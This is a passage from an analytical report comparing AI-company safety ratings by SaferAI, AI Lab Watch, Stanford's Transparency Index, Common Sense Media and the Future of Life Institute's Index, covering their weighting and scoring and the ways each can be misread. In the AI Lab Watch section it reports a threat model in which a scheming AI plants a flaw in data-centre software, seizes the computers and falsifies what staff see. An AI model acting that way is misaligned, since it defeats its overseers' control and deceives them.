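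The ceiling probably overstates what one company could promise and keep. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with weaker models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because it faces less pressure to act on them. The ceiling also takes the highest of twelve marks on each criterion, so one overgenerous mark can raise it, while a mark that is too harsh usually has no effect.

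### Why the best score is only 34%

SaferAI rates AI companies against the risk-management practices of companies in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Stelling and colleagues call this standard aspirational and don't claim that any AI company could meet it today. They think low scores may be natural because the AI field is much younger than those industries.

Anthropic's score of 34% means that SaferAI found about a third of what it would like to see in writing. It does not mean that Anthropic has dealt with a third of the danger, or that it failed a test other companies could pass. Every company scored 0% on three of the criteria, including one for justifying a risk tolerance that departs from the norms of other industries.

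SaferAI's high standard is reasonable for companies that themselves warn of catastrophe, and regulators may well come to expect the same assurance from them as from a reactor operator. It also leaves companies room to improve their scores for years. But older industries can base their risk estimates on accident records and well-understood engineering, and AI companies mostly can't. SaferAI might therefore be asking for precision that nobody can yet honestly provide.

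The standard is also largely SaferAI's own. It comes from a 2025 paper on managing frontier AI risk, and three of the paper's six authors worked on the ratings. Many of the criteria overlap with practices that had broad support in an earlier survey of experts, but an expert who thought companies should focus more on testing models and less on committees would have chosen different criteria and weights.

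### Frameworks that have since changed

SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the new version as a substantial update. SaferAI's 50% rating for Anthropic's pause commitment applies to the older policy, which included a promise to pause unilaterally that the company has since dropped.

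This could be enough to change the leader. The pause criterion is worth 3.25% of the total, so cutting Anthropic's mark from 50% to 0% would cost it

0.0325 × 50 = 1.6 points.

OpenAI would move into first place if nothing else changed, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has sections on publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them, which could earn marks elsewhere. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but SaferAI left it out because it considered version 2.2 more comprehensive.

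Meta's scores are out of date too. It got 50% for its promise to stop development, but it weakened that promise in April 2026. SaferAI's scores are best read as a record of what companies had promised by late 2025.

### Comparing SaferAI's scores over time

For its first edition, in October 2024, SaferAI assessed all public documents, including system cards and research papers. Since 2025 it has assessed only frameworks.

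Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. First, a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described searching its models for dangers nobody had thought of. Version 2.2 of its policy didn't include a commitment to do this, so SaferAI couldn't tell whether Anthropic still did it and gave it 0% for this. Second, counting everything would favor companies that publish a lot. Third, system cards vary in detail, even between models from the same company.

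The narrower scope makes the ratings fairer between companies, but they can't be compared with the 2024 ratings. A company could lose marks between the first two editions without withdrawing any commitments, because some of its evidence no longer counted. The press reported in 2025 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen since the first edition, and the change in scope may have contributed to this.

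Comparisons since then are safer but still not very precise. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a sheet of marks for risk identification using SaferAI's criteria. They differ quite a lot from the ones in the current paper:

| Company | Risk identification, July 2025 | Risk identification, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% |
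| Meta | 33% | 23% |
| xAI | 5% | 22% |

xAI and Google DeepMind published new frameworks in between, which may explain their scores. Stelling and colleagues list no other company as having updated its framework during their analysis, so the changes for Meta and OpenAI probably come from the marking. OpenAI's mark for justifying the risks it leaves out, for instance, went from 10% to 50%. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed, but it has merged some criteria. It used to mark the methods and the expertise of a company's search for unknown risks separately, and now gives one mark for both.

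Meta's loss of 10 points in this dimension lowers its overall score by 2.5 points. That is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, or Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind. Small differences between companies or editions shouldn't carry much weight.

Comparing the wording of successive frameworks is a better way to tell whether a company has weakened its commitments. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research was "substantially accelerating" progress, with a doubling as an example. In the next version, the company dropped the example, stopped naming the three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, and added a clause letting it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Anthropic relaxed its requirements for protecting models against insiders one week before it released Claude Opus 4, which would have had to meet the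 original requirements.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may not reflect what happens inside a company, but they criticize companies for rarely explaining the changes. They cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as an exception because the company published extensive reasons for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally.

### Promises that companies may not keep

A company will score badly if it manages risk well but writes little about it, and may score highly if it writes well but does little to manage risk. SaferAI acknowledges both problems but argues that companies should publish these commitments, so a low score still means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

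xAI shows how far practice can depart from the text. It had committed in its framework to sharing test results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where a company would normally report them. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests also exceeded thresholds that xAI had set in a draft of its framework. In August, xAI published the final version without those thresholds. SaferAI gave this version 75% for publicly reporting risks, level with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The mark is for what xAI promised, and readers could easily take it as praise for openness.

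SaferAI also gives marks for having a process, whether or not it is a good one. A company would not necessarily lose marks for defining a clear danger threshold but setting it too high to catch anything, or for promising an outside audit and hiring an auditor who knows little about AI. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a company that scores 100% as having implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's own definition of the scale has similar wording. This is unfortunate because its researchers read only what companies wrote and could not check what they had implemented.

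The marking is also a matter of judgement. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. Unlike the Index's panel, they published a reason for each mark, so outsiders can find mistakes, including some in the company summaries. Google DeepMind is praised there for the three councils that it no longer names, and Meta for being the only company to monitor risks beyond its own models, although Google DeepMind scored 50% on that criterion and Meta 25%.

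### SaferAI's role in G42's framework

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, ranks third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this several times, including next to the results, but still rank G42 with the other companies.

This is a conflict of interest, because an organisation that designs the rating criteria and then helps with one company's written commitments can steer them towards a higher score, even without meaning to. G42's rank depends largely on governance, where it scored 90% for its risk committee and 90% for promising annual outside audits. On the other three dimensions alone, it would average about 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at 23%.

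G42's score also has an innocent explanation, since SaferAI wants companies to adopt these practices and a company that took its advice should score well on them. Anyone can use the published quotations to re-score G42 independently. Excluding G42 would lower the peer ceiling from 54% to about 52% and leave the median at 18%.

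## AI Lab Watch, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and Common Sense Media

SaferAI bases its ratings on only one kind of document. Other raters use a wider range of sources but cover only extreme risks, openness or child safety.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched his scorecard, AI Lab Watch, in April 2024 as an unfunded project with no ties to any organisation. In the discussion of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he said that he had originally hoped to attract public attention but had realised some weeks earlier that he was not on track to do so, and that he expected someone else to fill that niche soon. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index eight months after the launch.

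He rewrote the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. AI Lab Watch (2025) has seven categories, which he weights by how much they currently matter for safety and how much his criteria reveal about them. Stein-Perlman has since stopped updating the site. On 13 July 2025 the weights and scores were:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
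| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
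| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

The overall score is a weighted average. For Anthropic, it is

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27%.

More than three quarters of that comes from risk assessment and safety research. Stein-Perlman gave scheming, misuse and security a combined 45% of the weight, but no company scored above 12% in any of them.

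He chose this focus because he worries that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* describes how that might happen. He thinks AI that greatly speeds up AI research could plausibly appear as early as 2027. Anyone who stole the weights of such a model could quickly build something more powerful. A scheming model that the company used for its own research could also plant a flaw in the data centre's software, take control of the computers and falsify what staff see on their screens.

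This explains why scheming and security get a third of the weight, and why Stein-Perlman trusts written promises about security less than SaferAI does. A company could promise not to build a very dangerous model until it can protect the weights, but strong protection probably requires physical changes to data centres. A company that waited until it was ready to build such a model would have to carry on unsafely or pause while less careful rivals continued. He wants companies to start the work now, whether or not they have made the promise.

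Some of Stein-Perlman's other priorities would surprise people who share his general worry. He is not confident that preventing misuse is worthwhile, because he thinks misuse has "positive second-order effects". He presumably means that a limited attack would make governments and companies take the danger more seriously. Someone who considers an AI-aided biological attack the most likely catastrophe would hardly accept that reasoning, and would want to give misuse a weight much higher than 12%. Stein-Perlman is also unsure whether responsible companies should do more to help staff report problems to outsiders, while the Future of Life Institute devotes nearly half its company survey to whistleblowing.

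These weights are Stein-Perlman's own opinion. He calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorses his written explanations more than the numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why, in that case, the site displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information that a more cautious format would lose. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help people find the interesting parts of a very long text. Another reader asked what a score of 37% would mean, and nobody in the discussion answered.

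That question matters less if people use the scorecard as its author intended, because each cell in the table leads to an explanation. A reader who disagrees with the 44% for Anthropic's risk assessment can look at what Anthropic did, although the ranking is easier to repeat than the explanations behind it.

The scores also leave out things that outsiders can't see. After the 2024 launch, a commenter said that Google protected its models better than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but could not find objective criteria for judging this from public information. In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 5% for security, Anthropic 3% and OpenAI 0%. The category concerns defence against the most capable state attackers, so low scores are unsurprising, but a company with much better everyday security would gain almost nothing.

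None of AI Lab Watch's seven categories covers present harm. Misuse prevention covers only catastrophic misuse, so a company would lose no marks there for a chatbot that encouraged self-harm or an image generator that made sexual deepfakes. Quillon, the invented company with a harmless chatbot and no plan for dangerous models, would score close to zero. The percentages, such as Anthropic's 27% and Microsoft's 3%, do not measure how dangerous a company's assistant is to use. A hurried reader could easily miss this, because the site's short introduction describes its subject simply as what companies are doing "in terms of safety".

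### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. For the third edition, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators:

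| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Sources of training data, pay of the people who produce it, computing power, energy and water |
| Model | 30 | Architecture, tests of abilities and risks, safeguards, stages of release |
| Downstream | 36 | Number and location of users, deletion of user data, incident reports, enforcement of usage rules |

The team contacted 23 companies and asked each to submit a report on its practices. 30% agreed, down from 74% in 2024. Seven of the 13 companies in the final ranking wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent and checked everything it found. They also discussed the findings with companies, which could clarify their practices and disclose more.

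This gives companies an easy way to raise their scores, which suits the researchers, who want more disclosure. In the 2024 edition, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into the exercise. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team.

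The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. The companies fell into three groups:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. The middle group includes all five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from being very open. This is slightly at odds with the team's broader conclusion, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* repeats, that scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency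 rather than on industry-wide incentives. Both could be true if the incentive to avoid last place is common but weak.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and the researchers describe the fall as a loss of the earlier progress. That is partly right. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. But two other things changed as well. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team raised the standard for several indicators and added new ones. The team also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been

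(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 = 49.

The 2024 average also included five companies that the team did not score again. A fair comparison would use the same companies and indicators, and the fall would probably be considerably smaller than 17 points.

### Disclosure and safety

The indicators mostly record whether information is public, so a company can disclose a great deal and still be unsafe. One indicator gives credit for publishing risk thresholds, but its definition would allow a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. Another gives credit for testing safeguards and publishing the results. A company that reported its safeguards fail half the time would earn the same credit as one that reported they almost never fail.

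Risk is also a small part of the total. Five indicators cover a model's risks and five cover the measures against them, including protection of the weights. A company that disclosed nothing about either could still score 90, more than any company except IBM received.

IBM shows the difference between openness and preparation for catastrophe. It has the highest transparency score on record, 95, but it was one of the six signatories of the Seoul commitments missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies with published safety frameworks, even though it had promised to publish one. This may not be very dangerous, since IBM's models are less capable than the leading ones, but a reader who took the 95 as a safety score could miss it.

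Conversely, a company might test its models carefully and protect them well but tell the public very little. Some secrecy can even make models safer. AI Lab Watch advises companies not to publish research that makes models more capable unless it also improves safety, and notes that some safeguards work better if attackers don't know the details. The Stanford team, by contrast, gives points for releasing training code, a detailed description of the architecture and the weights.

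These goals conflict most clearly over model weights. A company that publishes them gains a point for transparency but loses points in the Future of Life Institute's Index, where companies get credit for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. Publishing weights does not guarantee a good transparency score. The five companies that publish them outscored the other eight on average, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential, averaged only 30. DeepSeek, for example, lets users download and run its model but discloses little about the data used to train it.

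Google and OpenAI scored no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and components. They probably withhold it more for competitive reasons than for safety, and outsiders have no reason to assume that a secretive company is careful. But the lack of disclosure doesn't show that either company's models are dangerous. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave both companies a C+ for Risk Assessment, the joint best grade in that domain.

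Transparency still matters for safety because every other rating depends on it. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests used to measure its models' abilities. If the answers were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Companies also often publish results without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the test, so raters have to trust the figures or ignore them.

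Some of the agreement between ratings may come from this dependence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the first three places among the eight companies that both the Stanford team and the Future of Life Institute rate. They may well be the most careful of the eight, but reviewers also have the most to read about them, so the two rankings are not independent evidence that they are safer.

### Common Sense Media

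Common Sense Media rates AI products for the risks they pose to children and teenagers. It labels each product's risk as minimal, moderate, high or unacceptable. A parent can use such a label directly to decide whether to allow a chatbot, which is hard to do with a grade for a whole company, such as a C+.

In September 2025 Common Sense Media rated two versions of Google's Gemini, one for children under 13 and one for teenagers, as high risk. It objected that both seemed to be the adult product with some protections added, and said a product for children should suit their stage of development from the start. It had already rated Meta AI's risk as unacceptable, ChatGPT's as moderate and Claude's as minimal. These ratings apply to the products as they were in 2025, and a company can change a chatbot's safeguards or replace its model within weeks.

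Claude's rating depends partly on who is supposed to use the product, because Anthropic restricts it to adults. Keeping children out is a reasonable way to protect them if it works, but the rating doesn't mean that a distressed adult would be safer with Claude than with ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media rates individual products rather than companies. If a company offered a safe homework assistant and a dangerous companion chatbot, the first could get a good rating and the second a bad one, and neither would offset the other. But this also means that the ratings for Gemini can't serve as a grade for Google. Google could have other AI products that are safer or more dangerous for children, and some of its most serious decisions, such as whether to release a model that could help with a cyberattack, have little to do with any children's product.

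The four assistants nonetheless rank in much the same order as their makers do in the Index's Current Harms domain, where in July 2026 Anthropic had a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C, and Meta had a D-. The ratings are ten months apart and only one is specifically about young people, so the match could be partly luck. But it suggests that how a company treats its youngest users is a fair indication of how it handles present harm more generally.

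A Common Sense Media rating is a much weaker clue to catastrophic risk. A company could earn the best label for a chatbot that never discusses self-harm with a teenager, yet protect its model weights poorly and have no plan for a model that escapes its control. A company that sold its most capable model only to laboratories and armies might have no product for Common Sense Media to rate.

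## How company rankings change with the weights

The Future of Life Institute publishes a grade for each of the Index's six equally weighted domains, so readers who prefer other weights can calculate their own ranking.

### Recalculating the July 2026 ranking

In this recalculation, the Current Harms grade stands for present harm. The average of Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety stands for catastrophic risk. The calculation leaves out Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, which cover both. Letters convert to numbers on the usual scale, where a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and so on. Google DeepMind's score for catastrophic risk, for example, is

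(2.3 + 2.0 + 1.0) / 3 = 1.77.

| Company | Published rank | Present harm | Catastrophic risk | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.7 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2.0 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2.0 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| Meta | 4 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 1.7 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 1.7 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| xAI | 7 | 0.0 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
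| Mistral | 9 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded letter grades, and an F can represent any score from 0 to almost 0.7. Averaging all six letter grades even puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, the reverse of the published order.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places under any weighting of present harm and catastrophic risk. Anthropic leads clearly on present harm but by only 0.13 on catastrophic risk. Both companies got a C+ on Risk Assessment, but OpenAI did slightly better, and the decimals lost in converting scores to letter grades could be enough to put it ahead on catastrophic risk as a whole. Anthropic's first place is much more secure across all six domains. If the other five domains had equal weights, OpenAI would overtake it only if Risk Assessment had well over half the total weight.

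Below the top three, the order depends heavily on the weights. If *w* is again the weight on present harm, the scores of Meta and Z.ai are

Meta: 0.7*w* + 1.00(1 − *w*)

Z.ai: 1.7*w* + 0.23(1 − *w*)

and they are equal when *w* is about 0.43. Anyone who gives present harm more weight than that would put Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud above Meta. With the lost decimals, the true figure for Z.ai could be anywhere from about 28% to 57%.

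The Index weights the two kinds of harm one to three, which favours Meta. Someone who thought them equally important, which is not an unusual view, would probably rank the two Chinese companies above Meta.

The weights matter even more for xAI. It ranks fifth if present harm gets less than about 16% of the weight, and falls behind DeepSeek if present harm gets more than about 45%. A school choosing a chatbot has good reason to care about xAI's F for Current Harms. An official worried about AI-aided weapons might care more that xAI has at least published a safety framework, which Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not.

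Different weights could also have changed the leader in an earlier edition, from July 2025. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a B for Current Harms and Anthropic a B-, so OpenAI would have ranked first on present harm alone. But if the other domains shared the remaining weight equally, Current Harms would have needed about 70% of the total to put OpenAI first overall, based on the letter grades.

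### Why Existential Safety barely affects the ranking

Two domains with the same nominal weight can have very different effects on the ranking. Suppose a course has two exams that each count for half the mark. If every student scores between 40 and 45 on one and between 10 and 90 on the other, the second exam largely determines who comes top. A domain's effective weight, meaning how much it moves the ranking, depends mainly on how widely the companies' scores in that domain differ.

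The standard deviation measures this spread and is roughly the typical distance between a company's score and the average. The table also shows each domain's contribution to the variation in overall scores, calculated by dividing the domain's covariance with the overall score by the variance of the overall score.

| Domain | Average | Standard deviation | Share of variation (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
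| Existential Safety | 0.40 | 0.57 | 11% |
| Current Harms | 1.28 | 0.90 | 15% |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.23 | 0.93 | 18% |
| Information Sharing | 1.60 | 0.95 | 19% |
| Risk Assessment | 0.99 | 1.01 | 19% |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.97 | 1.04 | 20% |

Existential Safety has a nominal weight of 17% but an effective weight of only about 11%, because six companies got an F and the other three are within a third of a letter grade of each other. It lowers every company's score but does little to separate them. Without it, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from a C+ to a B- and OpenAI's from a C to a C+. The order would stay the same, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose scores are almost equal.

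Governance & Accountability has nearly twice the effective weight of Existential Safety, which may surprise readers who know the Institute mainly for its warnings about extinction. A company would climb the ranking more by publishing a good whistleblowing policy than by modestly improving its plans for controlling future AI, unless reviewers gave the improved plans a much higher grade.

It would be a mistake for the Institute to correct for this by stretching the Existential Safety scores until they were as spread out as the others, because that would turn the small gap between a D and a D+ into a large one. A domain in which no company does well should have little influence on which company comes first.

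Five of the six domains order the companies in much the same way, and Current Harms is the exception. Its correlation with the overall score is 0.82, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 for the other domains. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 that they are unrelated. If the Institute dropped Current Harms, xAI would rise from seventh place to roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

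Across the nine companies, grades for present harm and catastrophic risk have a correlation of 0.69, but nearly all of that comes from the gap between the top three and the rest. Among the other six, the correlation is −0.09, close to zero. Six companies with rounded grades provide only weak evidence, but there is no sign among them that companies that do better on present harm are also better prepared for catastrophe. The top three do well on both, perhaps because they have enough staff and money to work on both, or because they publish more for reviewers to read.

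### When a good grade makes up for a bad one

Z.ai is the real company most like Quillon, the invented one with a harmless chatbot and no plan for catastrophe. Z.ai got a C- for Current Harms but an F for both Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. About a third of its overall score comes from Current Harms.

Higher scores in other domains can also offset a low score for present harm. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI the only F for Current Harms but still ranked it fourth of eight companies. If the F counted as zero, xAI averaged 1.40 in the other five domains, compared with about 1.14 for Z.ai and 1.06 for Meta, which kept it ahead of both. If Current Harms had counted twice, xAI would have fallen to last.

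A rater could stop high grades in some domains from offsetting low grades in others by giving each company the grade of its weakest domain. Under this rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would have received a D+ in July 2026, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

Scoring each company by its lowest grade is harsh and discards most of the evidence. Existential Safety is the weakest domain for each of the top three, so their other grades wouldn't matter. Meta, which has a safety framework and had outsiders test its model before release, would tie with Mistral, which got an F in five domains. A company with two Fs would gain nothing by raising only one of them. Each company's score would also depend on a single grade, so one unusually strict panel could distort it more than it could distort an average of six domains.

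A milder rule would average the domains within each kind of harm and then take the lower of the two results. The scores would be:

| Company | Lower of the two scores | Which one is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.10 | Catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI | 1.97 | Catastrophic risk |
| Google DeepMind | 1.77 | Catastrophic risk |
| Meta | 0.70 | Present harm |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | 0.23 | Catastrophic risk |
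| xAI | 0.00 | Present harm |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | Catastrophic risk |
| Mistral | 0.00 | Both |

Under this rule, a company could still offset weak testing with a good written framework, but a safe chatbot would not make up for having no plan. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would stay below Meta, and xAI would join DeepSeek and Mistral at the bottom. Readers would also learn which kind of harm each company most needs to work on. However, Anthropic would have less reason to improve its Current Harms grade, because raising it from a B- to an A would not change its score.

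### Where the scorecards disagree

Three scorecards cover catastrophic risk, and five companies appear in all of them:

| Company | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, April 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |

All three ratings put Anthropic first and xAI last. They differ most on Meta. SaferAI puts it one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, and the Index also places Google DeepMind well ahead.

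Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories and all six of the Index's domains, so no change of weights in either scorecard would put Meta ahead.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to SaferAI's focus on the commitments in companies' frameworks. Meta commits more explicitly to working out how a disaster could happen and gives more detail on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relies more on flexible wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also count things outside the frameworks, such as research, where Google DeepMind is far ahead.

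This explanation is reasonable, but Meta's one-point lead is too small to need much explaining. Meta scores higher on three of SaferAI's four dimensions, while Google DeepMind scores 27% to Meta's 20% on risk treatment, which covers safeguards. If risk treatment counted for about a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be ahead. Meta's near tie with Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings does need explaining, because Meta is far behind it in other ratings.

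AI Lab Watch also differs from the other two in placing Google DeepMind above OpenAI, and this difference does depend on the weights. OpenAI scored 32% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind scored 13%, but that category has only 8% of the weight. If it had about 23% of the weight, OpenAI would come second. Google DeepMind's lead comes mostly from safety research and planning, and OpenAI scored 0% for planning.

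The scorecards still agree fairly well overall, with correlations across these five companies ranging from 0.72 (SaferAI and AI Lab Watch) to 0.94 (AI Lab Watch and the Index). With so few companies, one changed score could shift these figures a lot. All three scorecards rank Anthropic first, but because the Index reuses evidence from the other two, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent ratings.

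### Lessons from ESG ratings

Investors have long dealt with conflicting ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as water use, labour practices and executive pay. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, which predict whether a borrower will default, the correlation between agencies is 0.99.

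The study separates three reasons why two ratings of the same firm can differ:

- **Scope:** the agencies consider different subjects. One might include lobbying while another ignores it.
- **Measurement:** they consider the same subject but judge it by different evidence. One might assess labour practices by how many staff leave, another by how many workers sue.
- **Weight:** they disagree about how much each subject matters.

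To find out how much each reason contributes, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and calculated each agency's score for every firm in each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings from those scores. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

The agencies' measurements sometimes differ even on matters of public record, which is hard to excuse. Their scores on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board had a correlation of only 0.59.

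The 6% is compatible with the recalculated Index, where new weights were enough to move Meta below Z.ai. Berg and colleagues studied agencies that each spread their weight over dozens of subjects, while the recalculation shifts a large share of the weight between two. Giving present harm a weight of zero is the same as leaving it out, so it counts as a difference of scope. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have both deliberately left present harm out.

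Scope is probably the main reason AI scorecards disagree, since only some count research. Differences in measurement also contribute. The Index's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks but ranked Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-), the reverse of SaferAI's order. This may be partly because SaferAI assessed Meta's earlier framework.

Berg and colleagues also found that when a rating agency gave a firm a high score in one category, it tended to give that firm high scores in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for which firm and which category the agency was scoring. The same could easily happen in the Index, where one reviewer may grade a company in several domains and a good impression of its research could raise its governance grade. The close agreement between five of the six domains is consistent with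 such an effect, but also with some companies simply being more careful than others. The Institute could test for a rater effect using the individual grades, which it keeps confidential.

The ESG percentages (56%, 38% and 6%) don't apply to the AI scorecards, which have only five companies in common, too few to divide disagreement into percentages reliably. The comparison is also limited because the ESG agencies were all trying to measure roughly the same thing in the same year, whereas the AI scorecards have different aims and appeared up to a year apart. A company can replace its main model and rewrite its safety framework in that time.

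Berg and colleagues argue that credit rating agencies agree so closely partly because creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, while ESG performance depends on values that differ between people and change over time. AI safety is more like ESG in this respect. Raters who agreed on every fact about Meta could still disagree about how much weight to give its record with children relative to its plans for dangerous models.

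Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making all ESG raters use the same method, because this would fix an imperfect measure in place, make it easier for firms to manipulate, and discourage anyone from improving it. They also find that ESG scores contain useful information, especially about stock returns, even though raters disagree. This is a good argument for keeping several AI scorecards, but a weaker one for averaging them, because errors tend to cancel out only when raters make them independently, and a mistake in SaferAI's evidence could also end up in the Index.

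## How the letter grades are read and misread

Few readers will recalculate a ranking. Most see the Index as a letter grade in a news story, often without the numerical score, and some of those grades would change if the score changed by a few hundredths of a point.

### From score to letter

The Future of Life Institute treats each letter's value on the American scale as a minimum. A B- starts at 2.7, so Anthropic got a C+ for its 2.66. A D- starts at 0.7, so xAI got an F for its 0.65. If the Institute had used the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would have a higher grade:

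| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of the Institute's main findings is that inadequate safety is a global problem. It cites as evidence the three companies that got Fs, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If the scores were rounded differently, only Mistral would get an F. The finding is probably still right, since no company on any continent did well.

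Rounding down is reasonable. If a B- stands for a standard, a company that falls just short of it shouldn't get one. F is awkward because it covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7, while most other letters cover 0.3 or 0.4 points. xAI's score is about twice Mistral's, but both companies get an F.

OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C shows how little can lie behind a change of letter. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave it 2.31, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. It now has 2.28. If one of four reviewers lowered OpenAI's grade in one domain from a B to a C+, its overall score would fall by

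(3.0 − 2.3) / (4 × 6) = 0.03,

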